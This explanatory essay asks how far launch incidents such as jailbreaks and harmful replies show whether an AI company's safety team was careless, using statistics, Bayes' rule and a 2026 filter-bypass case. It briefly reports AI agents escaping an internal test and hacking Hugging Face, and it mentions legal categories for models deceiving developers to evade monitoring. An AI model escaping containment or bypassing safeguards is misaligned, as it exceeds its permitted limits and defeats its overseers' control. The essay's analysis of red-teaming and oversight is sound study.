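The commenters also disagreed about Anthropic's experiment from earlier that year, in which 324 crowdworkers attacked a chatbot. One pointed out that the crowdworkers had done far less damage to Anthropic's best model than the public did to ChatGPT in a day, which suggests that a company can't easily replace the public with hired testers. The reply was that Anthropic's own staff had found role-play attacks informally, so the hard part was building a model that resists attacks, not finding them. That reply is convincing about role-play, but it doesn't show how many other attacks the staff missed.

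OpenAI staff's comments to Heaven in early 2023 mostly support Christiano. OpenAI seems to have known that ChatGPT could be jailbroken and to have underestimated the crowd trying to do it. But the staff made these comments after the launch, and Yudkowsky had already explained why he would discount such testimony.

### How a company could prove what it knew

Yudkowsky also said he would change his mind if a company showed its critics predictions that it had written down and circulated among its staff before a launch. The predictions would have to be detailed enough that the actual outcome matched them and a much milder one would have been a pleasant surprise.

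The company could also announce on launch day that it had found kinds of attack that reliably beat its filters, that it expected people to discover some of them immediately, and that it planned to keep the product running when they did. To make the announcement more credible, Yudkowsky suggested publishing hashes of the four best attacks. The company would reveal the text of those attacks once the public had found them. If the public found something much worse, the company would admit that it had learned something.

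A hash is a short fingerprint that a program calculates from a text. SHA-256, a common standard, turns a text of any length into 64 characters. For "hello" they begin 2cf24dba, and for "Hello" they begin 185f8db3. Anyone who has the text can calculate its hash instantly, but recovering an unknown text from its hash, or finding a second text with the same hash, is meant to be practically impossible. A company can therefore publish the hash of a jailbreak without revealing it, and if the company later releases the text, anyone can check that it matches.

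A match proves little more than that the company had that exact text by the date it published the hash. A company could publish 10,000 hashes, reveal only the four that matched attacks the public had found, and seem to have remarkable foresight. Yudkowsky's plan limits this trick by using only four hashes. A company could prevent it entirely by promising to reveal every text eventually, including attacks that nobody else discovered.

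Outsiders could identify a short or famous prompt by hashing thousands of likely prompts and checking for a match. The usual remedy is to add a long random string to the text before hashing it and to reveal the string along with the text.

A hash also covers only the exact text that was hashed. If a company had committed to a prompt about a villain in a play and Twitter users found one about a pirate, the hash would still be valid, but people would have to judge whether the two prompts were the same attack. Hashing a description of the weakness, with several examples, would probably work better than hashing a single prompt.

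Even a perfect set of hashes can't show what a company overlooked, or that it was right to release the product. The company's lawyers might well object to the idea, because proof that it knew about a weakness would also show that it launched the product with that weakness.

OpenAI has since done part of what Yudkowsky asked for by using deployment simulation to forecast GPT-5.4's failure rates and publicly registering the forecasts. They were specific enough to test, and some turned out to be wrong. However, they covered everyday conversations rather than attacks, which were the subject of the 2022 argument.

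### How far an incident should move the odds

Outsiders rarely have such a record, so they have to infer the team's quality from what happened. Bayes' rule gives the size of the inference:

Odds of a careless team afterwards = odds beforehand × (chance of the incident with a careless team ÷ chance with a careful team)

The fraction in brackets is the likelihood ratio. If it is close to 1, the incident tells us almost nothing, however bad it looked.

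The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose 20 of 100 companies have careless safety teams and 80 have careful ones, so the odds of carelessness are 1 to 4. During the launch period, someone publishes a jailbreak for 95% of the careful teams' products and 99% of the careless teams'. An ordinary request causes serious harm with 10% of the careful teams' products and 50% of the careless teams'.

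| Event in the launch period | Chance with a careful team | Chance with a careless team | Likelihood ratio | Chance that the team is careless (20% before) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Someone publishes a jailbreak | 95% | 99% | 1.04 | 20.7% |
| Nobody publishes a jailbreak | 5% | 1% | 0.2 | 4.8% |
| An ordinary request causes serious harm | 10% | 50% | 5 | 55.6% |
| No ordinary request causes serious harm | 90% | 50% | 0.56 | 12.2% |

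A jailbreak barely changes the estimate, while serious harm from an ordinary request multiplies the odds by five. Under these assumptions, Yudkowsky could have been right that OpenAI's team lacked imagination, but the jailbreaks would have been very weak evidence for it.

The second row shows that a launch without any published jailbreak would be as strong a sign of a careful team as serious harm is of a careless one, but only about 4% of launches would qualify. In practice, a launch is quiet because hardly anyone used the product.

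The first ratio is probably about right, because the launches from Tay to GPT-5 all had a widely shared failure or a published jailbreak within days, whatever testing the company had done. The ratio of five is much more doubtful. To estimate it properly, we would need to identify the careful teams without looking at their incidents, and nobody has such a list. If careful teams had a 30% chance of this kind of incident instead of 10%, the ratio would fall to 1.7, and an incident would raise the chance that a team was careless only from 20% to 29%.

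The ratio also depends on the number of users. Suppose both kinds of company had ten times as many users, with the same filters and the same independent risk from each user. The chance of avoiding serious harm would fall from 90% to 35% (0.9^10) for a careful team and from 50% to 0.1% (0.5^10) for a careless one. The chances of at least one incident would then be 65% and 99.9%, a ratio of only about 1.5. An incident at a company with hundreds of millions of users is therefore weaker evidence of carelessness than the same incident at a small company. The number of incidents would still help distinguish the teams, because the careless team would average about seven and the careful team about one.

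The strength of the evidence also depends on how much detail we include when describing the incident. "Grok made a sexualised image of a real person" could be true of a well-guarded image generator that somebody had worked hard to trick. The actual events were much more damning, because plain requests were enough and the share of such images fell sharply once X and xAI acted. All of that would be very unlikely to happen at a careful company, so the likelihood ratio for the full story is high.

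That ratio describes the whole company, though, and the safety team is only part of it. Staff can warn that a feature is dangerous and be overruled, or, like some of OpenAI's safety staff in 2022, not know that a launch has happened. Suppose that 60 of the 100 companies have a careful team whose advice managers follow, 20 have a careful team whose advice managers ignore, and 20 have a careless team. If each company in the first group has a 10% chance of causing serious harm and each company in the other two has a 50% chance, there will be 26 harmful launches on average. Of these, 10 come from companies with careless teams and 16 from companies with careful ones, so even after this worse kind of incident, it would be more likely than not that the safety team had done its job.

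### Hindsight and luck

People who know how something turned out tend to overestimate how predictable it was, which psychologists call hindsight bias. In an experiment published in 1975, Baruch Fischhoff had people read about a nineteenth-century war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal. He told some groups how the war ended, with a different ending for each group. Each of these groups tended to think its ending was more likely, given the earlier events, than people who had heard no ending did.

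A hostile tester may have tried Tay's repeat function early on, but that is easy to say in hindsight, and a fair judgment has to consider everything else the testers could have tried. If a team lists 200 things that might go wrong at a launch, each with a 1% chance, on average two of them will happen. A journalist who later gets the list can correctly write that the company had been warned about those two problems. But the company had also been warned about 198 others that never happened, and it probably couldn't have fixed all 200 before launch.

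Hindsight bias affects the company's staff as well. Yudkowsky wanted written predictions partly because OpenAI's staff might honestly forget they had ever expected anything other than what happened. Staff can use a dated record to answer unfair criticism, and critics can use it to check whether the staff's account has changed.

Luck also makes it harder to judge a safety team by its product's launch. Among the 100 companies in the table above, an ordinary request causes serious harm at 8 careful companies and 10 careless ones. The other 10 careless companies cause no such harm. Anyone who judges by results will condemn 8 careful teams and admire 10 careless ones.

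A better test of a decision is whether it was reasonable given what people knew at the time. Launching a chatbot that people could jailbreak into explaining how to hot-wire a car may have been sensible, for the reasons Christiano gave, even though embarrassment was almost certain. It would usually be a bad decision to launch a product with a known 30% chance of seriously hurting someone, even if nobody got hurt.

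### Claude Fable 5

Few companies have faced consequences as serious from a launch incident as Anthropic did in June 2026. It released Claude Fable 5 to the public on 9 June. The same underlying model powers Mythos 5, which has fewer filters and was available only to a small group of trusted organisations for defending computer systems. On 12 June, the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend access to both for all foreign nationals, including the company's own foreign employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it withdrew both models from everyone.

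The law firm Greenberg Traurig's client guide, *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, describes the order as an escalation in the use of export controls on AI. The controls lasted until the end of the month. Stanciuc (2026), in *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return*, reported that the Commerce Department had lifted them, and Fable 5 returned on 1 July after a 19-day absence.

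#### The government's reasons

The government's letter gave no details of its national security concern, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Anthropic understood that officials had learned of a way to bypass Fable 5's filters. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), published on the day the controls ended, adds that the order came after the government learned of a report by Amazon researchers, who had got Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how an attacker could exploit one of them.

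It is unclear whether that was the whole reason. Zafar (2026), in *Anthropic Restores Claude Mythos and Fable Access*, wrote that the Commerce Department had never explained the controls, and that they came after the Pentagon flagged Anthropic as a supply chain risk. Willison (2026) quoted a news report in which a source familiar with the administration's thinking said the solution might be an "attitude fix", so that officials no longer felt dismissed. If relations between Anthropic and the government were part of the reason, the order is even weaker evidence about Anthropic's filters.

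There is a serious argument for the government's action, although officials didn't make it in public. Anthropic described Mythos 5 as better at finding and exploiting vulnerabilities than any other model and all but the most skilled human experts. Fable 5 was the same model behind filters. When somebody gets past those filters, nobody can be sure within a few days how much further the method might go. If the worst outcome is bad enough, a small increase in its probability can justify a pause. The argument doesn't depend on Anthropic's team having been careless, because justifying a temporary stop takes much weaker evidence than blaming someone.

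However, the order was an odd way to act on that argument because it applied only to foreign nationals. If Anthropic had been able to check nationality, every American could have kept using the bypass.

#### Anthropic's objections

Anthropic complied but said that a narrow potential jailbreak shouldn't be grounds for recalling a product used by hundreds of millions of people. It argued that applying this standard across the industry would "essentially halt all new model deployments" by the leading companies. Evidence from other launches supports this. People reported jailbreaks of Grok 4 and GPT-5 within two days of launch, and AISI has found a universal jailbreak, which works on many different harmful requests, in every system it has tested. A regulator could spare most of the industry by applying the standard only to models with exceptional hacking abilities, but testers also attack those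 models hardest.

Anthropic said the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a transparent and fair process set out in law, but that this order didn't meet that standard.

Anthropic also disputed that the bypass had revealed anything dangerous. In its tests, weaker models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could identify the same vulnerabilities. Every model it tried could write the same demonstration code, even Claude Haiku 4.5, one of its older small models. If these results are right, the Amazon researchers got past a filter but obtained nothing that an attacker couldn't get elsewhere, and it is doubtful whether this was a harmful output at all. But almost all the known details come from Anthropic, which had an obvious interest in playing them down.

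Some security specialists thought the requests were legitimate. Willison quoted one critic's argument that the requests had worked because they were defensive, and that Anthropic couldn't block them without making the model worse at fixing bugs. Willison called the situation "such a mess" and blamed decision-makers without technical knowledge, who had spent months hearing about models that could "craft cyber attacks" and now seemed ready to ban any model that could help people secure their code.

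#### What the bypass showed about the team

Before the launch, the US government, AISI, several private organisations and Anthropic's own staff spent thousands of hours attacking Fable 5's filters. In the final month, Anthropic moved staff from other teams to double the number of people working on the filters. None of the testers found a universal jailbreak. A careless company would be unlikely to prepare this much, so the preparation is better evidence about the team than anything that happened in the three days after launch.

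The Amazon report should hardly change the estimate, because someone was nearly certain to find a narrow bypass within days, whether the team was careful or careless. A universal jailbreak would have changed it more. Anthropic knew of none by 30 June, which is mildly reassuring, although the public had only had three days to look for one.

Anthropic had also warned at the launch that it was probably impossible to make a model fully resistant to jailbreaks. This was more informative than OpenAI's 2022 warning because Anthropic distinguished narrow jailbreaks from universal ones. Yudkowsky could still complain that the warning was too vague to be proved wrong. Anthropic said in its 12 June statement that someone would probably find a universal jailbreak eventually, so even the worst kind of failure would have fit its prediction.

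Jailbreak reports are an especially bad measure of the team behind Fable 5 because its filters blocked many requests that were probably harmless. Anthropic set them this way deliberately, since a wide safety margin makes a dangerous request less likely to get through. It made the margin much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model, and users complained. Anthropic says the only requests that jailbreaks reported by the end of June got past the filters were within this margin.

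A classifier with a wider safety margin blocks more harmless tasks, which gives people more blocks to get around. In a hypothetical example, one company's classifier blocks 100 dangerous tasks and nothing else, while another's blocks the same 100 tasks and 900 harmless ones. If testers get past a random 1% of each company's blocks, they will on average have one success against the first company and ten against the second, nine of them harmless. The two classifiers are equally good at stopping dangerous tasks, but the more cautious company looks ten times worse if people only count successes.

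#### The new classifier

To get Fable 5 back online, Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the technique described in the Amazon report in over 99% of cases. *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* (Poireault, 2026) correctly ties that figure to the one technique. Readers could easily mistake the figure for the share of all jailbreaks that Anthropic now blocks, which nobody has measured.

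Even for this technique, a 1% failure rate would give someone who made 100 independent attempts a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. Anthropic says what gets through in those rare cases may not be detailed enough to help an attacker. It also reports that CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, tested the old and new filters and agreed that both were extraordinarily strong. If CAISI thought that about the old filters, it is hard to see the original bypass as a sign of poor work.

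The new classifier flags harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging, roughly as the critic quoted by Willison had predicted. Anthropic had said that the bypass involved only routine defensive work, yet it made the product worse at routine work to block it. That tradeoff may have been reasonable for getting the model back to its users, but it probably did little for their safety. An outsider who counts only incidents would still record the change as an improvement.

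#### Which jailbreaks should worry people

After the dispute, Anthropic began drafting a common scale for the severity of jailbreaks with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. The proposal has four criteria:

- Capability gain is how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond what other tools, including weaker models, already offer.
- Breadth is the number of different harmful tasks the same technique works for.
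- Ease of weaponisation is how little skill and effort an attacker needs to turn it into a real attack.
- Discoverability is how easily other people can find or obtain the technique.

On Anthropic's account, the Amazon finding would score low on the first two. Anthropic hasn't published scores for it.

The scale is meant to help companies and governments decide how urgently to respond, so it would need some adjustment before anyone used it to judge a safety team. Capability gain depends heavily on how powerful the model is, and the safety team may have had no say in that. Discoverability is more relevant. A company's testers should have found any serious jailbreak that an amateur can find in ten minutes, but a good team could easily have missed one that takes experts weeks of work with automated tools.

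The penalties companies suffer don't follow any such scale. Grok posted millions of sexualised images, many of real people, and X kept the service running with restrictions. Anthropic had to withdraw Fable 5 completely over outputs that, by its account, weaker models could produce. The length of an outage or the number of headlines is therefore a poor guide to how badly a safety team performed.

A clean record can also mislead. If a company held back its next model because it thought its filters weren't good enough, it would have no launch incident, but its filters would be no better than before.

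## Measures for comparing safety teams

A company's incident record depends not only on its safety team but also on the size of its audience, its luck and its managers' decisions. Eight other measures reflect the team's own work more directly, although a company can game all of them if it knows how outsiders will judge it.

| Measure | What it shows | Who holds the data | How a company could game it |
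|---|---|---|---|
| Failures per million replies, or per other unit of exposure | How often the product fails in use | The company | Define failure narrowly, or search for failures badly |
| Severity | How much damage a failure did or made possible | Victims and the company | Grade its own failures leniently |
| Whether an ordinary request was enough | Whether the filters missed something easy | The user and the company, who both have the full conversation | Call any unusual request an attack |
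| Whether the team named this kind of failure beforehand | Whether the team knew the product's weaknesses | The company, unless it published a list or hashes | Name hundreds of risks, or name them vaguely |
| Time to a fix | How fast the company responds | The company knows when it first heard; outsiders can see when the failure stops | Start the clock at the first headline |
| Recurrence | Whether the fix dealt with the underlying weakness | Anyone who can retest the product | Describe each repeat as a new problem |
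| Accuracy of published forecasts | Whether the team understands its model | The company, which counts the real failures | Forecast only failures whose rates hardly change |
| Harmless requests wrongly refused | What the filters cost ordinary users | The company; outsiders can test with their own prompts | Train the model on public test prompts, or give vague answers instead of refusing |

Outsiders can detect some attempts to game one measure by checking it against another. A chatbot that refuses everything produces no harmful outputs, but it also wrongly refuses every harmless request. A company that blocks only the exact wording of a jailbreak scores well on time to fix but poorly on recurrence. OpenAI's apparent patches to DAN in early 2023 would have shown this pattern, since users had a new version working within days.

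The share of a product's replies that are harmful is the most useful measure for comparison and the hardest for outsiders to obtain. Companies would have to let an auditor draw a random sample of replies from each product and grade all the samples by the same rules. Without that, we can't tell whether a company with a low rate has good filters or a narrow definition of harm.

If outsiders can check only one thing about an incident, it should probably be whether an ordinary request was enough to produce the harmful output. They can often check this by trying the request before the company changes the product.

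### Three incidents against six

Suppose two chatbots each send the same number of replies in a year, and one has three viral failures while the other has six. If both were equally likely to fail, each of the nine failures would be like a coin toss, as likely to happen at one company as at the other. Nine tosses give a split at least as uneven as three to six, in either direction, in 260 of the 512 possible outcomes (a two-sided p-value of about 0.51). Chance alone would therefore produce a gap at least this large about half the time.

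This doesn't mean that the teams are equally good. The 95% interval for the first company's true rate runs from about a twelfth to 2.3 times the second's, so the data are compatible with a large difference in either team's favour. Even if the products' true averages are three and six incidents a year, the first will have at least as many incidents as the second in about one year out of five.

If one company has three incidents a year and another has six, the p-value for the difference doesn't fall below 0.05 until the counts reach about 14 and 28. That takes almost five years, and both companies would have replaced their models many times by then. The evidence is weaker still if three of the six incidents came from one jailbreak that people copied.

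Harmful replies are more common than viral incidents, so counting them makes a comparison less subject to chance. If an auditor graded equally large samples of replies from two companies and found 300 harmful ones from the first and 600 from the second, chance would be very unlikely to explain the difference. However, a team that is good at preventing common failures may still be bad at preventing the rare ones that hurt people.

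### Hospitals, YouTube and self-driving cars

In 2005 the statistician David Spiegelhalter adapted a chart called the funnel plot to help health regulators compare hospitals of very different sizes. Each hospital is a dot, placed horizontally by the number of deaths expected given its patients and vertically by the ratio of actual to expected deaths. Curved lines mark how far chance alone is likely to move that ratio. With 4 expected deaths, the 95% limits run from almost zero to about twice the expected number, but with 100 they run from about 80% to 120% of it, so the lines form a funnel. The guide *Funnel Plots for Indirectly-standardised ratios* warns against using a league table instead, partly because a hospital with many elderly patients may have more deaths without giving worse care. Because no adjustment for such differences is perfect, the funnel described in REF's *Methods for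 Comparing Clinical Outcomes across Institutions*, a case study from Britain's assessment of university research, stops narrowing for the largest hospitals.

On a funnel plot with 4.5 expected incidents for each company, the companies with three and six incidents would both fall well within the limits. But unlike hospital patients, some chatbot users try to cause failures, so the expected number depends on how many people attack the chatbot and how hard they try. Outsiders can't measure this, and it changes with the company's reputation. Attackers also copy each other, so failures come in clusters, and one popular jailbreak could push a good team outside the limits. Regulators can widen the limits to allow for this, but then they will miss more of the bad teams. They could instead use the statistics to decide where to inspect, as hospital regulators do. *Statistical methods for healthcare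 regulation* (Spiegelhalter, Sherlaw-Johnson and colleagues, 2011) describes a move towards "risk-based" regulation, which directs inspections to the places that seem to need them most. An unusual incident rate is likewise a good reason to inspect a safety team's records, but it is weak grounds for condemning the team without an inspection.

YouTube publishes a violative view rate, the share of video views that go to videos that break its rules. The company estimates it by having reviewers judge the videos in a sample of views. According to Google's *Transparency Report*, the rate fell from 0.63–0.72% at the end of 2017 to 0.08–0.09% at the end of 2024. Because YouTube samples views, popular videos that break the rules count for more than obscure ones. Google's figure for AI Overviews apparently did not give more weight to harmful answers that more people saw. YouTube's *Building greater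 transparency and accountability with the Violative View Rate* argues that the rate is a better measure than how fast the company removes videos, since one video may get 100 views in a day while another gets thousands in its first few hours. But the rate depends on the rules, and it rose slightly when YouTube tightened its gambling policy in early 2025, according to Google's *YouTube Community Guidelines enforcement visible changes*.

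A chatbot company could sample replies in the same way, but the result would mean something different because a jailbreaker both causes the harmful reply and receives it, while someone who watches a banned video usually didn't upload it. A company could therefore lower a single combined rate by banning jailbreakers without improving its filters, so it would have to report elicited and unelicited failures separately. The rate would also barely change if a jailbreak produced real help with a weapon once in 100 million replies, even though that might be the product's most dangerous failure.

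Makers of self-driving cars have to show that fatal crashes, which are already rare, are even rarer with their cars than with human drivers. In the United States, about 1.09 people die for every 100 million miles driven. *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 RAND report by Kalra and Paddock, calculates that self-driving cars would need to go 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that they are no deadlier than human drivers, which is the rule of three again. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take 12.5 years to cover that distance. Estimating the death rate to within 20% would require about 96 deaths and 8.8 billion miles. If the cars were 20% safer than human drivers, a test would need 11 billion miles, or about 500 years with the same fleet, to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

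The figure of 96 applies to any rare event that happens independently and at a steady rate, so it would apply to chatbot failures that met those conditions. If 1 reply in 100,000 is harmful, finding 96 harmful ones takes about 9.6 million graded replies. A popular chatbot writes that many quickly, so the main obstacle is grading them. The assumption of a steady rate is a bigger problem, because plenty of people are trying to break chatbots, whereas hardly anybody is trying to make a self-driving car crash. A chatbot's failure rate can jump on the day someone posts a new jailbreak. Kalra and Paddock's recommendations suit chatbots better than their arithmetic does. They recommended pilot studies before widespread use, and regulation that keeps producing new evidence and changes in response to it.

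### Large companies and total harm

An obvious objection to dividing by exposure is that it excuses large companies for the harm they cause. Suppose a chatbot with 100 million users seriously harms 1 user in a million each month, and a chatbot with 1 million users harms 5 in a million. The larger chatbot's rate is a fifth of the smaller one's, but it harms 100 people a month, compared with 5.

The objection is right about responsibility. A hundred people have a claim against the large company, however many other users were fine. But the total number of people harmed is a bad measure of a safety team's skill, because it can grow with the audience even while the filters improve, and safety teams seldom decide how many users a product has. Judging by the total alone could also lead to more harm. If the large company closed and all its users moved to the small one, the number of people harmed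 each month would rise from 105 to 505.

A company should publish both the rate and the total. Outsiders should use the rate to judge the team and the total to judge what the company owes the public. A company's large size is also a reason to demand a lower rate. Halving the rate would spare 50 people a month at the large company and two or three at the small one, and the large company can probably better afford the work. YouTube publishes the rate but not the total. When it introduced its view rate in 2021, it would not say how many times people had watched the offending videos before it removed them, NZ Herald reported. Even at a rate of 0.08%, every billion views include 800,000 views of videos that break the rules.

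### What the law makes companies report

California and the European Union now require some AI companies to report serious incidents, but the public can't use those reports to compare safety teams.

California's law, SB 53, applies to developers of the most computationally expensive models. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) reproduces the text, which defines four kinds of "critical safety incident":

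- Someone gains access to a model's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour), alters them or steals them, and a person dies or is hurt.
- A catastrophic risk becomes real harm. Such a risk involves more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident.
- The developer loses control of a model, and a person dies or is hurt.
- A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

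The developer has 15 days to report an incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services, or 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. Tay's tweets, the glue on the pizza and Grok's sexualised images would almost certainly not have qualified as reportable. *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) points out that three of the four categories of incident require actual harm, that New York and Illinois use the same definition, and that a report needs little more than a date and a brief summary.

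An incident in the summer of 2026 showed how high the threshold is. OpenAI disclosed that AI agents had escaped from an internal test and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Arnold and Llerena thought it was unclear whether OpenAI had to report the hack. At a hearing in August, a state official said it "did not meet the threshold", according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site. The legislator who chairs the committee said it was unclear whether anyone was complying with the law. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on putting SB 53 into practice, concludes that California still has to make sure the government receives enough information about serious incidents.

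Cal OES's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* describes a confidential state portal where members of the public can submit incident reports. They can't read other people's reports, which SB 53 exempts from California's public records law. From 1 January 2027, Cal OES must produce a yearly report for the governor and legislature, but its information will be anonymised and aggregated, so it won't show which company had which incident.

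The EU's definition of a serious incident is broader. It covers cases in which an AI system directly or indirectly leads to a death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, or a breach of laws that protect fundamental rights (DLA Piper, 2025). A suicide that a chatbot had encouraged could qualify, and Grok's images of real women might. Article 55 of the EU's AI Act (2024) is the most important rule for chatbots. It requires makers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" to report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office "without undue delay". A separate article covers high-risk systems (European Commission, draft guidance, 2025). The duties for general-purpose models began in August 2025, and the Commission could enforce them from August 2026 (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Overview of the Code of Practice*,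 2025).

These reports also go to officials, who don't have to publish them. Neither law requires companies to report the number of replies or users, so even a regulator that had every report couldn't calculate a failure rate. Outsiders therefore still depend on what companies choose to release and how often. In 2026 Meta switched to publishing its reports on how it enforces its content rules twice a year, as its *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) announced.

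### Judging one launch

Suppose a company launches a chatbot that sends 2 billion replies in its launch period and makes the news three times. On day 2, someone publishes a jailbreak that produces instructions for stealing a car. On day 9, a newspaper reports that the chatbot has been telling people who ask about a common heart drug that they can safely double the dose, and that two of them were hospitalized. The company fixes this on day 11, but on day 23 the same advice appears in Spanish. A smaller rival launches in the same month, sends 200 million replies and makes the news once.

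An auditor grades 500,000 random replies from each chatbot and investigates the incidents.

| Measure | Finding | What it suggests about the team |
|---|---|---|
| Failures per 100,000 replies | 8, against the rival's 15 | Better than the rival at preventing common failures |
| Severity | Two people in hospital; the car instructions were already online | The drug advice matters far more than the jailbreak |
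| Ordinary request enough? | Yes for the drug advice, no for the car instructions | The filters missed something easy |
| Named beforehand? | The jailbreak matched one of 12 published hashes; none concerned medicines | The team knew about jailbreaks and had overlooked medicines |
| Time to a fix | 2 days after the headline, but 8 days after a user first complained | Slower than the company would like to admit |
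| Recurrence | The drug advice came back in another language | The first fix was too narrow |
| Forecasts | 8 of 10 within a factor of two; assuming no change from the last model would have got 7 | Hardly anything |
| Harmless medical questions refused | Up from 3% to 14% after the fix | The fix was crude as well as narrow |

The auditor found 40 harmful replies from this chatbot and 75 from the rival, a difference in failure rates that would arise by chance only about once in 1,000 comparisons. The number of headlines, three about this chatbot and one about the rival, is almost useless for comparing them, especially as this chatbot sent ten times as many replies.

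But the low failure rate doesn't excuse the drug advice. If 500 people received it, a random sample of 500,000 replies had only about a 12% chance of including even one of those answers. The team could therefore be better than its rival at everything the auditor sampled and still be careless about medicines. The evidence suggests it was careless, since people were bound to ask a public chatbot about common drugs and no attacker was involved. The recurrence is the most damaging finding because the team already knew about the problem and should have tested the fix in other languages.

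The company's responsibility doesn't depend on how good its safety team is. At 8 harmful replies per 100,000, it sent about 160,000 of them, compared with the rival's 30,000, and it owes something to the two people in hospital.

The auditor should also find out what happened to the user's complaint on day 3 and who decided how much testing to do. If the complaint never reached the safety team, most of the delay was somebody else's fault. If the team asked for two more weeks to test medical advice and managers refused, the managers deserve most of the blame for the original failure, though the team would still have to explain why nobody tried the question in Spanish.
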